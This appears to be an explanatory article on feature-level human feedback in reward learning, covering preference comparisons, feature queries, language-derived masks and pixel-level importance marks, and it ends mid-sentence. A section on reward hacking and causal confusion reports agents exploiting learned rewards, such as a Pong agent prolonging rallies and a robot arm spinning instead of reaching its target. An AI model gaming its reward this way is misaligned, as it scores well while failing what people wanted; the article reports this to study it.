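# Human feedback on features and goal states in training AI agents

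## What is feature-level feedback, and how does it differ from rating whole behaviours?

Feature-level feedback is information a person gives a learning machine about particular aspects of a situation, such as the speed of a car or the distance between a cup and a laptop. It usually accompanies the more common practice of rating or comparing whole behaviours. Both are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training AI systems for tasks whose aim is hard to write as a formula. RLHF is best known for its use in training chatbots, but most research on features has used robots, video games and simulated cars.

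An *agent* is a system that acts, such as a robot arm or a program that plays a game. At each step it receives an *observation*, such as a camera image or a list of measurements, and takes an action. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions, and a *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions that the policy produces. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer also writes a reward function, which gives every state and action a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that function. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a robot that helps in a household and a car in busy city traffic. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore replaces the written function with a *reward model*, usually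 a neural network, which learns from people's judgements how to score behaviour.

### Comparing two behaviours

The usual method comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). While the agent practises, the program picks pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person says which clip is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared, in which case the program drops the pair. The program fits the reward model to all the answers so far, and the agent keeps practising with the model's scores as its reward. These steps run in parallel throughout training. Contractors took three to five seconds to judge a typical pair, and on a set of simulated robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched training with the true reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned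 to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, from 900 comparisons made in under an hour. Christiano and colleagues used comparisons instead of scores because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing clips.

To turn such answers into a reward, they used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A ≻ B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

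Here A and B are the two trajectories, A ≻ B means that the person prefers A, and P is the predicted probability of that answer. R(A) is the total reward of A, the sum of the reward model's scores over all its steps. The exponential function, exp, turns any total into a positive number, and the division makes the probabilities of the two possible answers add up to 1. The same formula can be written as 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))), so only the difference between the totals matters. If the totals are equal, the probability is one half. It is 0.73 if A's total is higher by 1, and 0.88 if it is higher by 2. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts who will win.

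Fitting the model means searching for scores that make the recorded answers likely. For each answer, the program adds the negative logarithm of the model's predicted probability for that answer to a running loss. An answer with a predicted probability of 0.88 adds only 0.13, while the opposite answer would have added 2.13, so confident mistakes increase the loss much more. Many versions also multiply each trajectory's total reward by a *rationality coefficient*, β. A high β means the person almost always picks the trajectory with more reward, and a β of zero means they choose at random.

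### A robot, a cup of coffee and a laptop

Suppose that a robot carries a cup of coffee across a desk on which a laptop stands. Two *features* of its path may matter: the clearance between cup and laptop, and the smoothness of the movement. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, simulated a fuller version, in which the arm also had to mind a person, the height above the table and the tilt of the cup, and in which an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker lay about without mattering at all. Two features are enough here. As in that work, let the reward be a weighted sum:

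R = w₁ × clearance + w₂ × smoothness

The weights w₁ and w₂ express how much the person cares about each feature, and the robot has to learn them. Suppose the person sees two paths and prefers path A, which scores 2 points higher than path B on both clearance and smoothness.

The difference in reward is 2w₁ + 2w₂. Someone who cares only about the laptop (weights 1 and 0), someone who cares only about spills (0 and 1), and someone who cares about both equally (½ and ½) would each prefer A with a probability of 0.88. The robot therefore can't tell from the preference which of these people answered, and repeating the question would not help. The difference between them matters later, when the robot has to choose between a smooth path over the keyboard and a jerky one around it. A rating has the same weakness. If the person gives path A eight points out of ten, the robot has to work out two weights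 from one number.

The robot can still learn the weights. A pair in which one path is smoother and the other keeps further from the laptop would separate the two concerns, and Merker and colleagues have the robot search for the pair whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most. Resolving the ambiguity is therefore partly a matter of asking enough questions, and it can take many, because a choice between two options carries at most one bit of information. Kaufmann and colleagues also list the small amount of information per answer as a drawback of comparisons.

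Even with better pairs, the usual Bradley-Terry model assumes that a person's answer depends on the total reward, and it has no term for what the person was looking at. People cannot attend to everything at once, as Merker and colleagues point out. If someone watched only the cup, their answer will be about smoothness, but the model will attribute part of it to clearance.

Ratings and comparisons also leave different gaps in the learned reward. *MAVRL* (2026), a study of reward models that learn from several kinds of feedback at once, shows this in a simple grid world. Comparisons covered much of the grid but could give high reward to squares the agent often passed through, even if they were not the best places to be. Ratings reliably identified the goal square but left the reward of the squares around it vague.

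### Importance marks and goal states

Feature-level feedback supplies the missing information directly. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from instance-level feedback by its *target*, meaning what the person judges. In instance-level feedback, the target is complete states and actions, such as everything that happened along path A. In feature-level feedback, it is a set of features that need not correspond to any one state or action. For example, "more clearance is better" applies to path A, path B and paths the robot has never tried.

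People can give such information in two forms, and each leaves out what the other supplies.

A person uses an *importance mark* to show that something matters. They might tick "clearance" on a list, paint over the laptop in a camera image, or just look at it while an eye tracker records their gaze. The mark doesn't show whether more or less of a feature is better. A person might mark clearance because the robot should keep the cup away from the laptop, or because it should bring the cup right up to the laptop, where the user is sitting and wants a drink. A comparison can provide this information. If the person prefers path A and marks clearance as the reason, the robot can infer that more clearance is better and attribute the choice mostly to clearance rather than smoothness. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, built their method on this pairing. After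 each comparison, the robot also asks which feature was most responsible for the choice, a question called a *feature query*.

With a *goal state*, the person describes or shows how things should be at the end. For example, the cup should stand upright and full on the coaster to the right of the laptop. A photograph can convey this, and so can a partial description that fixes a few values and leaves the rest open. The goal state makes it clear whether the robot has succeeded, but not which route it should take. The robot can carry the cup in a wide arc or straight across the keyboard and succeed either way, so a goal state alone does not settle the question about clearance.

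With an importance mark, the person comments on something in front of them, but a goal state may never have occurred, so the person has to imagine it, find a picture of it or arrange the objects by hand.

Feedback can name a feature and also specify its acceptable values, as in "keep the cup at least 20 centimetres from the laptop". *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) uses this richer kind of feedback, which it defines as a person assigning a number to a set of features, rather than to one trajectory as in a rating.

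### How researchers classify it

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023) distinguished between instances and features when designing *RLHF-Blender*, software that collects many kinds of feedback in one format. The software classifies each piece of feedback along six dimensions, including how long a stretch of behaviour it covers, whether it is absolute or relative, and whether it concerns an instance or a feature. They name gaze tracking and requests for desired goal states as ways to obtain feature-level feedback, so their category included both importance marks and goal states from the start. Users can also brush over an image to highlight the regions that matter or do not matter. The scheme is meant for storing data. Metz and colleagues had not yet run a large user study at the time, and the scheme provides no evidence about which kind of feedback teaches an agent better.

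The 2024 framework is based on a survey of 141 papers and has nine dimensions. One of them, the *content level*, adds *meta-level* feedback to the instance and feature levels. In the framework's running example of a household robot, a score from 1 to 5 for one of the robot's actions is instance-level feedback, and a remark that the owner likes the yellow tablecloth in summer is feature-level feedback. If the owner mentions having bad eyesight and trouble telling small objects apart, that is meta-level feedback. It has no direct bearing on the reward, but it should change how much weight the robot gives to the owner's other answers.

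The boundaries between levels are less firm than the scheme suggests. Gaze was one of the two standard examples of feature-level feedback in 2023, but Metz and colleagues put it at the instance level in their 2024 table of established feedback types. Either choice is defensible. A recorded gaze picks out a region of an image, which looks like a feature, but the person was watching one particular episode and may not have intended to teach anything.

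Kaufmann and colleagues classify feedback by its use, based partly on whether it is enough to learn a reward model. Critiques and comparisons are enough, and the survey calls them primary. Importance labels are supplementary because they mark features as important for a task, and another kind of feedback has to specify that task. The survey treats goal states separately, as a form of *initialisation*. Initialisations are examples of finished tasks, or demonstrations, that give a reward model its starting point before interactive feedback refines it.

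That separates what *RLHF-Blender* had grouped together, which seems right for importance marks. As in the coffee example, the robot cannot learn from a mark without a value whether to approach the laptop or avoid it. The placement of goal states has more to do with the survey's scope, which is feedback that people give while the agent is learning. Unlike an importance mark, a set of goal states does include a judgement of what is good, and a training program can turn it into a reward by scoring how closely a state resembles the examples.

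Many papers use the term *descriptive feedback* for much the same thing. Metz and colleagues call the term weakly defined and tie it to the feature level. "Descriptive" refers to the person's intention, which is to describe something and not to grade or instruct, while "feature-level" refers to what the person talks about. Feedback can therefore be about features without being purely descriptive. For example, someone who says that they like blue pillows better than green ones is comparing features but also grading them. In their 2025 paper, Metz and colleagues remark that almost any statement about a task and its surroundings could count as descriptive, before they settle on a narrower definition with numbers attached to features. This let them train reward models on descriptions alone, which would be impossible with marks that only show which features are important.

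### Reward hacking and causal confusion

*Reward hacking* is one of two kinds of failure that explain much of the interest in features. It means scoring well on the reward signal without doing what the person wanted. Christiano and colleagues saw this in the video game Pong when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The reward model had learned only part of the game's goal, and the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

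*Causal confusion* is reliance on a feature that accompanies the right behaviour in training but does not cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A program learns to drive by copying a human driver, and its camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The program learns to brake when the light is on, so on the road it fails to brake for pedestrians. A second program with the dashboard masked out drives better, even though it has less information.

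That program copied actions, but reward models can make the same mistake, and more comparisons do not reliably correct it. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on about 52,000 comparisons each. They generated the answers from a known true reward, so human error played no part. In one task, a robot feeds a patient with a spoon. Nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, where moving the spoon further in one direction also brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward the direction, and the robot trained on it moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it. As in the coffee problem, two features rose together in the data but only one mattered.

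Ordinary accuracy checks did not reveal the fault. In another of the tasks, where a robot arm has to reach a target, the reward model correctly predicted 96.6 per cent of the comparisons in a test set. The policy trained on it reached the target in 10 per cent of attempts, against 83 per cent for a policy trained on the true reward. It had learned to fold the arm and spin, which the reward model scored above reaching the target, so causal confusion had led to reward hacking. Results improved sharply when Tien and colleagues removed the joint angles and joint speeds from the reward model's input, since the true reward does not depend on them. They could identify these inputs because they knew the true reward, but outside a simulation, someone has to tell the system which measurements are irrelevant.

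## How does naming the features that matter change the estimated reward?

In the coffee example, a preference for path A could have come from someone who cared about the laptop, about spills or about both. The method of Basu and colleagues keeps all these possibilities open. The robot holds a *belief*, which assigns a probability to every candidate set of weights, and each answer shifts the belief towards the weights that would have made that answer likely. The shift follows Bayes' rule:

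new belief in w ∝ old belief in w × P(answer | w)

Here w is one candidate set of weights, and P(answer | w) is the probability that a person with those weights would give that answer. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". After multiplying, the robot rescales the results to add up to 1.

For a comparison, P(answer | w) comes from the Bradley-Terry formula. The feature query that follows it needs a formula of its own.

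### How a person picks a feature

A feature can explain a preference only if the person cares about it and the two paths differ in it. The formula multiplies these two quantities:

P(f | w) = exp(β · |w_f| · |d_f|) / Σᵢ exp(β · |wᵢ| · |dᵢ|)

Here w_f is the weight of feature f, d_f is the difference between the two paths on that feature, and the sum runs over every feature on the robot's list. The rationality coefficient β has the same role as in comparisons.

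Basu and colleagues print the formula in two versions. Equation 4 uses the plain weight, and equation 12, which they used to estimate β from a pilot study, uses its magnitude. Only the magnitude fits their description of a person who names the feature that best accounts for the difference in reward. Suppose someone strongly dislikes jerky movement (weight −1) and cares a little about clearance (weight 0.2), and the two paths differ by 2 points on each. With the magnitude and a β of 1, this person names jerkiness 83 per cent of the time. With the plain weight, they name it 8 per cent of the time, and a robot that heard "jerkiness" would take it as a sign that the person *likes* jerky movement. With the magnitude, the answer doesn't show whether the person likes or dislikes the feature, so the robot has to infer that from the person's choice between the paths.

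Now take the original pair, in which path A scores 2 points higher than path B on both clearance and smoothness. Suppose the robot considers two kinds of person equally likely. One has weights of 1 for clearance and 0.2 for smoothness, and the other has them the other way round. With β = 1, the answers have these effects:

| Answer | Probability if weights are (1, 0.2) | Probability if weights are (0.2, 1) | Belief after this answer |
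|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers path A | 0.92 | 0.92 | 50 : 50 |
| Names clearance | 0.83 | 0.17 | 83 : 17 |

Both people gain 2.4 points of reward from path A, so the preference leaves the belief evenly split between them. The word "clearance" moves the belief to 83:17, which lowers the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.65, a reduction of about 0.35 bits.

With only two features, a comparison can give the robot as much information as a feature query if the robot finds the right pair of paths. Suppose path C has 2 points more clearance than path D but 2 points less smoothness. The first person prefers C with a probability of 0.83 and the second with a probability of 0.17, the same probabilities as for the feature query. The feature query still has two advantages. It provides information even from pairs whose comparison is useless, and with seven features its answer can carry up to 2.8 bits, while a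 choice between two paths carries at most 1.

Basu and colleagues also assume that, for a person with given weights, the two answers are independent, so a mistake in the comparison doesn't affect the feature answer. But the model allows combinations of answers that make little sense, such as preferring A and giving as the reason a feature on which B was better. They mention a stricter version that would exclude these combinations, but don't adopt it.

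### Choosing the question

The robot can learn faster by choosing which pair to show. Basu and colleagues use a rule called *volume removal*, which looks for the question whose answer should strip the most probability from the candidate weights. The quantity it maximises simplifies to

score = 1 − Σ p(a)²

where p(a) is the probability that the robot currently gives to answer a, and the sum runs over all possible answers. In a *rich query*, their name for a comparison followed by a feature query, an answer is a combination such as "path A, because of clearance". The score is high when the robot cannot predict what the person will say.

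Unpredictability is a poor guide to which question the robot should ask. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that no question scores higher on it than a comparison of two identical paths. In the coffee example, a comparison of identical paths and the comparison of C and D both score 0.5, although the robot learns nothing from the first and 0.35 bits from the second. Rich queries have the same problem, because someone who sees two identical paths has to guess the feature as well. Bıyık and colleagues recommend *information gain* instead, which is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the person's weights. For identical paths that is 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and for C and D it is 1 − 0.65 = 0.35. The rule therefore favours questions that the robot can't predict but the person can answer with confidence. It also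 lets the robot subtract a penalty for each question, such as one based on the time it takes, and stop when no remaining question's information gain exceeds its penalty.

Basu and colleagues chose their questions from a prepared pool of 7,000. Every path in the pool was the best for some plausible set of weights, which probably kept out most identical pairs.

The flaw may help to explain an odd result about people who can't name a feature. Basu and colleagues let simulated users answer "I don't know" when all the features had contributed about equally, in which case the robot learned from the comparison alone. In a test with one set of true weights, this raised the robot's belief in weights close to the true ones from 0.6 to about 0.8 after 40 questions. Letting the robot anticipate such answers when it chose its questions should have helped further, but the figure fell to 0.23, about as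 bad as with no feature queries. Basu and colleagues suspected that volume removal worked poorly with the more realistic model of the user. They kept the option to skip for their study with real people.

### Simulated drivers and real ones

Basu and colleagues used driving style as their test case. They described a simulated car's behaviour with seven features: how close it kept to the centre of its lane and to the edge of the road, how well it lined up with the road, its distance from other cars, its speed, whether it kept to the right-hand lane and whether it reversed. They drew up 20 true weight vectors and had a program answer up to 40 questions according to each. When the answers were error-free, rich queries gave better results than comparisons on all four measures, including the probability assigned to the true weights and the reward the car lost by following the learned weights instead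 of the true ones.

Rich queries also did better than comparisons alone when the simulated users made mistakes, but the feature answers may not explain all of the advantage. In the pilot study, people compared paths much more reliably when they also answered a feature query, with an estimated β of 5.65, against 1.6 for comparisons alone. For two paths whose rewards differ by 1, this means choosing the better one over 99 per cent of the time instead of 83 per cent. Basu and colleagues gave the two methods different noise levels in the simulation, so part of the advantage could come from more reliable comparisons. A separate test kept the comparisons perfect to isolate the effect of the feature answers. Performance matched that of comparisons alone when the simulated users named features at random, and rose to that of a perfect informant as their answers became faultless.

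Ten students then trained the car themselves, with 20 questions of each type. Afterwards they watched pairs of drives in 10 new traffic situations. One drive in each pair followed the reward learned from rich queries, and the other followed the reward learned from comparisons. The students chose the rich-query drive 74 per cent of the time, and rated it higher for matching what they wanted and for balancing safety with efficiency.

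The study held the number of questions equal, but not the time or the number of answers. A rich query asks for two answers, so someone who skipped nothing gave 40 answers with the rich method and 20 with the other. The two methods also showed people different pairs. To make the feature answer useful, the rich method picked paths that differed in only a few features, and such paths are easier to compare. This may be why people's comparisons became more reliable, although participants credited the feature queries with improving their judgement (6.3 on a scale of 7). The 74 per cent therefore reflects all these differences together. To isolate the effect of naming a feature, a study would have to show both groups the same pairs and ask only one group which features mattered.

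### Inferring irrelevance from what people leave out

In Basu and colleagues' model, the answer "clearance" makes a large weight on smoothness less likely, but a small one is still quite possible. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) draw the much stronger conclusion that a feature left out of the answer probably didn't matter, because people explaining a choice usually mention what did. Linguists call such inferences *pragmatic* because they depend on what a speaker chose to say as well as what the words mean.

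The main task is to choose tasty mushrooms, which have six features: texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell. People say which of two mushrooms they prefer, and they can also compare them one feature at a time, for instance by saying that they prefer the colour of mushroom A. Both kinds of answer enter a joint loss:

total loss = (1 − m) × example loss + m × feature loss

The example loss and the feature loss both use the Bradley-Terry formula. The example loss compares the two mushrooms' total rewards, and the feature loss compares what a single feature contributes to each total. The number m sets the balance between the two losses, and 0.5 worked best. Unlike Basu and colleagues' feature queries, these feature comparisons show which option the person prefers on a feature, but they give little information about how much the feature matters to that person. Both people in the coffee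 example would prefer path A's clearance and path A's smoothness, so the robot still couldn't tell them apart.

The relative importance comes from a third kind of answer, in which the person describes in words which features mattered. The program then creates new training pairs by swapping the two items' values for every feature the description left out. Peng and colleagues give the example of two items with feature values (0, 1) and (10, 2). The person prefers the first item and says that the first feature decided it, perhaps because it measures poison. The program swaps the values of the second feature to get (0, 2) and (10, 1), and records that the person prefers (0, 2).

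With a linear reward, swapping pushes the weights of unmentioned features towards zero. The original answer also fits someone who ignores poison and dislikes the second feature, with weights of 0 and −1, since the items then score −1 and −2. On the swapped pair, the same weights give −2 and −1 and predict the wrong choice. If the program trains on just these two pairs, the loss is smallest when the second weight is exactly zero, because any other value lowers the loss on one pair by less than it raises it on the other.

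The number of made-up pairs grows quickly with the number of unmentioned features. If a person names two of the six mushroom features, the program can swap any combination of the other four. That gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations, including swapping nothing, so one answer yields 15 new pairs. The count is lower if the two mushrooms already agree on an unmentioned feature, since swapping equal values changes nothing. All 15 pairs depend on the same inference about what the person meant, so they are worth much less than 15 further answers.

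### Mushrooms and flights

In the first simulations, Peng and colleagues used rewards that depended on one, three or all six of the mushroom features. The full method needed the fewest examples to reach an accurate reward, and plain comparisons did worst. Feature comparisons and swapping each helped on their own. The advantage was greatest when few features mattered, which makes sense because a user who cares about every feature mentions them all and leaves nothing to swap. The set-up suited the method because the true rewards were weighted sums, the learned models were linear, and the simulated users named exactly the features that mattered.

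The second test used real descriptions from an existing data set about booking flights. People had received a reward function over eight features, such as price, airline and number of stops, and described it in their own words. One wrote "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". GPT-4, a language model, turned each description into a list of relevant features. Over 20 reward functions, the full method again learned faster than plain comparisons, even though the descriptions were messy and nobody had tuned GPT-4's instructions very carefully.

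Finally, 36 people recruited online answered 30 mushroom questions each. Twelve gave only comparisons, 12 also compared every feature, and 12 used the full method with descriptions. The full method produced the most accurate rewards, especially when few features mattered. People who compared every feature found the task harder (p = 0.02) and more frustrating (p = 0.01) than those who gave only comparisons, and they took longer (p = 0.03). People who used the full method did not differ significantly from the comparison-only group on any of these measures.

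With 12 people in each group, a test can easily miss a moderate increase in effort, so the study shows only that descriptions did not add a large burden. People found the full method less taxing than feature comparisons alone, which is surprising because it also asks for a description. Peng and colleagues suggest that mentioning the important features comes more naturally than judging all of them, but chance differences between the groups could also explain the result. The participants also worked from reward functions the researchers gave them, so they did not have to work out their own reasons, which people can get wrong.

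### When one weight per feature isn't enough

Both methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, with one fixed weight for each. This assumption doesn't fit every preference. For example, Peng and colleagues mention that someone may prefer a football to a basketball without any separate preference about bounciness, colour or size.

A more common problem is that a feature's importance changes with the situation. Clearance from the laptop matters when the cup is full but hardly at all when it is empty. If the person explains a choice while the cup is empty, they will probably not mention clearance, and the swapping step will push its weight towards zero for full cups too. Peng and colleagues try to avoid this by swapping only values that occur in the pair at hand and treating a feature as irrelevant only in that context. But the restriction doesn't hold in a linear model, because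 the same weight applies in every situation.

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, replace each raw feature with a *calibrated* one, which a small neural network computes from the raw value and the rest of the situation. To train the network, the robot shows a person two situations and asks in which one the robot better respects a particular feature. For clearance, the person might choose an empty cup close to the laptop over a full one close to it. If the cup is empty in both situations, the person can say they are equally good. The final reward is still a weighted sum, but over the calibrated features.

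In simulations with a robot arm, this method was up to 15 per cent more accurate than the best alternative after only 5 to 10 questions about overall preferences. However, it first needed 100 questions for each feature that depends on context. In a study with 12 people, ratings of the learned features improved with the number of questions and levelled off between 50 and 100. Six participants wanted roughly the same relation between a utensil's sharpness and its distance from a person, while the other six described five different variations. A robot that started from the most common pattern would therefore still have to ask users which relation they wanted.

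Some features also can't change independently. A wide arc around the laptop gives more clearance but is longer, so a program that swaps path length and leaves clearance alone may create a path that the robot can't follow. This doesn't matter for a linear reward over a list of numbers, because the program can score any combination. It matters when the reward model takes in whole images or texts, because someone then has to produce the altered version. Peng and colleagues give the example of toxicity, which nobody can swap between two answers while keeping everything else the same.

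### Silence and indifference

People may leave out a feature they care about for many reasons. Sometimes the two options don't differ in that feature. If both paths keep the cup perfectly upright, nobody will give tilt as the reason for a choice, however much they mind spills. The cautious form of swapping handles this well, because swapping two equal values creates no new pair. Peng and colleagues describe a less cautious form that gives the unmentioned features every possible value, which would teach the robot that tilt is irrelevant.

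A person may also leave out a feature because it mattered less than the one they named. In the worked example, someone with weights of 1 for clearance and 0.2 for smoothness names clearance with a probability of 0.83, compared with 0.88 for someone who doesn't care about smoothness at all. In Basu and colleagues' model, the answer is therefore almost no evidence about whether the second weight is 0.2 or zero, whereas swapping pushes it to zero. Setting one small weight to zero rarely does much harm, but the errors from several can add up. Suppose that a person names one feature with a weight of 1 and leaves out four with a weight of 0.3 each, and that path A is better by 2 points on all five. Of the 15 swapped pairs, 14 have the right label. The exception is the pair in which the program swaps all four unnamed features. Path A then gains 2 points of reward from the named feature but loses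 2.4 from the others, so the person would choose B.

The person may also not have been paying attention. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) studied this problem in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, using demonstrations in which a person guides the robot's arm. If the demonstrations pass the laptop at widely varying distances, the person may not care about the laptop or may have been busy keeping the cup level. The data fit both explanations equally well because a weight of zero and an attention of zero have the same effect in their model. The robot therefore uses the variation only to find doubtful features. A language model removes features unlikely to matter for the task. The robot then names the doubtful feature, for example by saying it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations.

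Twelve people tried this on a real robot arm. On a scale from 0 to 1, the learned reward improved by 0.021 on average when the robot named the feature. It got worse by 0.018 when the robot only asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when it first showed them what it had learned so far. These changes are small, and the robot always named the right feature because the researchers had chosen it. Still, the results suggest that people who watch a robot make a mistake may not see which feature it has misunderstood.

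In their later study, the source of the coffee example, Merker and colleagues replaced the new demonstrations with comparisons. The robot keeps what the demonstrations taught it about well-covered features, relearns the doubtful ones from scratch, and assumes that the weights of irrelevant ones are close to zero. In simulation, this starting belief alone improved the learned reward by 13 per cent after five questions. The robot can also tell the person which feature to look at, and then interpret the answer as depending only on that feature. In Basu and colleagues' procedure, the person instead names the feature after choosing.

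In a study with 12 people, the new starting belief and the request to look at one feature both improved the learned reward, and using them together worked better than using either alone. People also found the questions easier when the robot told them which feature to look at. But two participants were uncomfortable judging a single feature. One didn't know how much priority to give it over the others, and the other liked balancing the features. The simulations support their concern. When only one feature was in doubt, the narrow questions helped at first, but the learned reward got worse after more of them because the robot kept learning about one weight without learning how to balance it against the rest.

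### Telling a reward model in words what to ignore

The rewards discussed so far are sums over a short list of features. Many reward models instead take raw measurements as input. Unless someone specifies which measurements are irrelevant, these models are prone to the causal confusion that Tien and colleagues observed. Recent methods get this information from ordinary language.

In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) worked with a robot arm that hands over a coffee mug near a person and a laptop. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward from demonstrations. The robot's state consists of 19 numbers, including the gripper's position and rotation and the laptop's location. Each demonstration comes with an instruction like "Stay away from the laptop". A language model uses the instruction to produce a *mask*, which marks each of the 19 numbers as relevant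 or irrelevant.

The simplest way to use a mask is to set the irrelevant numbers to zero, but then a mistake in the mask deletes information that the robot needs. Hwang and colleagues instead add a penalty during training:

mask loss = Σⱼ |r(s with number j altered) − r(s)|

Here s is the state, r is the learned reward, and the sum runs over the numbers that the mask marks as irrelevant. The program adds random noise to one of these numbers at a time and penalises the model if the reward changes. This encourages invariance, meaning that the reward stays the same when something irrelevant changes. Because the model still receives all 19 numbers and is also trained to fit the demonstrations, strong evidence in the demonstrations can outweigh a wrong mask.

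A model that received the instruction as an extra input, but no mask, needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to do as well. For clear instructions, the language model found every relevant number, but about a fifth of the numbers it marked as relevant were not. For vague instructions such as "Stay away", nearly half of the marked numbers were irrelevant, and it missed 9 per cent of the relevant ones. With these masks, setting numbers to zero worked poorly, but the penalty still improved on the model without masks. To clarify vague instructions, a second language model compared the demonstration with the shortest path to the same goal to identify what the person had taken a detour to avoid. This removed many of the wrongly marked numbers, but the masks then missed slightly more of the relevant ones.

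These masks also depend on inferring that a feature is irrelevant because the speaker didn't mention it. Given an instruction about the laptop, the language model marks the bystander's position as irrelevant, although the speaker may have assumed that the robot would not bump into anyone. A penalty reduces the harm from such a mistake only if the demonstrations show the robot keeping its distance from the bystander.

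Words can also explain why one behaviour was preferred to another. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) at the University of Southern California attached a reason, such as "the cube is larger", to each preference. A language model turns the reason into a direction in the mathematical space where the reward model represents behaviour. Training splits each behaviour's representation into a part along that direction and a remainder, and requires the first part to account for the preference.

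They tested this with a robot that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red in some tasks and always blue in others, and in the test they swapped the colours. With camera images and two training tasks, a reward model trained without reasons chose correctly in only 17 per cent of the picking comparisons with swapped colours, so it had clearly learned to rely on colour. A version of Peng and colleagues' method raised this to 29 per cent, and the new method reached 71 per cent. With four training tasks, the figures were 53, 81 and 96 per cent.

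This tests only part of Peng and colleagues' approach. Images don't come with a list of features, so Hwang and colleagues had to leave out the swapping and keep only the extra loss for the stated reason. The result also depends on the mixture of tasks. If the larger cube had always been red, the model couldn't have learned from the data whether "larger" refers to size or to colour. And a program wrote all the reasons, so they were always correct.

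When people correct a robot, they do more than tell it which features to ignore. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a system called FLEX, which can add a feature, widen one from "laptop" to "electronic devices", or mask one so that the robot ignores it. In simple navigation tasks, the paper compares FLEX with a method that starts from a long list of features and can only mask them, so it cannot add a feature missing from the list. On a scale from 0 to 1, that method scored 1.00 when the correction required only masking, but 0.43 when it required both adding and masking. FLEX scored 1.00 when both were required.

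In a study with 12 people, participants also rated FLEX higher than the masking system for understanding what they meant. But they were correcting the robot towards common preferences chosen by the researchers, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. FLEX relies on a language model's common sense, which works less well for personal or unusual preferences. It also uses corrections only to identify which features matter. If someone says "Stay even further away from the laptop", FLEX ignores the word "further", so the robot has to learn the larger weight from demonstrations.

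## How does a mark on an image, or a recorded gaze, change what an agent learns?

Hwang and colleagues applied their masks to a list of 19 numbers, each with a fixed meaning. What a pixel shows can change from one image to the next. The laptop may cover one set of pixels now and a different set a second later, so nobody can declare a particular pixel irrelevant in every image. A person can still mark the laptop in each image, with a box or with their gaze.

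A training program can use such a region in two ways. It can alter the picture outside the region and train the agent to respond as it did before, much like swapping unmentioned features. Or it can train the agent's neural network so that the network's internal activity is strongest inside the region. As with any importance mark, the agent still has to learn what to do from another source, such as a game score, "good" and "bad" labels or a demonstration.

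### Penalties on irrelevant pixels

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) presents an early version of the idea for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. In one test, a network had to recognise handwritten digits in pictures with a small grey square in one corner. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. The network got 99.6 per cent of the training pictures right but only 55 per cent of the test pictures, although the same kind of network reached 96 per cent on test digits without squares. It had learned to use the shade, a simple case of causal confusion.

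The remedy was to mark the squares as irrelevant and add a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = Σ (A_d × g_d)²

A_d is 1 if someone has marked pixel d as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The *input gradient* g_d measures how much the network's output changes when pixel d gets slightly brighter, and the sum runs over all pixels. The network can keep the penalty low only by becoming insensitive to the marked pixels, so it has to learn another way to tell the digits apart.

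Ross and colleagues also considered requiring large gradients at the relevant pixels, but decided against it. If a picture clearly shows a seven, brightening one pixel slightly should not change the answer, even if that pixel belongs to the seven. Nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be, either. They kept the marked pixels in the picture instead of deleting them, because people's marks may be imprecise.

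The method can work with very few marked pictures. In another test, either of two rules would sort the pictures correctly, and the network learned the same one every time. It switched to the other rule when about 1,000 pictures, 5 per cent of the data, had marks on the pixels that the first rule used. Fifty marked pictures were enough if every training batch included some of them.

### Blurring what people leave unmarked

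An input gradient describes the effect of a tiny change. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020) uses larger changes to the picture and applies the idea to agents that learn by trial and error. In its method, EXPAND, the agent learns from a game's score, and every few rounds a person watches a replay, labels actions as good or bad, and draws boxes around the objects that mattered for the decision.

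Drawing boxes on every frame would take too long, so an object detector proposes them and a tracker moves them along with the objects. In the car-racing game Enduro, the software highlights all the cars and lanes, and the person only deselects those that don't matter. The program also copies each piece of feedback to the frames shown between 2 and 0.2 seconds earlier, on the assumption that the same objects mattered throughout.

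The program then makes five copies of each labelled picture, each with a different blur outside the boxes. As printed, the equations do the reverse. They set a mask M to 1 inside the boxes and apply the blur where M is 1, which would smear the important objects and leave the background sharp. Guan and colleagues describe the opposite in words, and in their example picture the taxi and its passenger stay sharp. The formula that fits the description is

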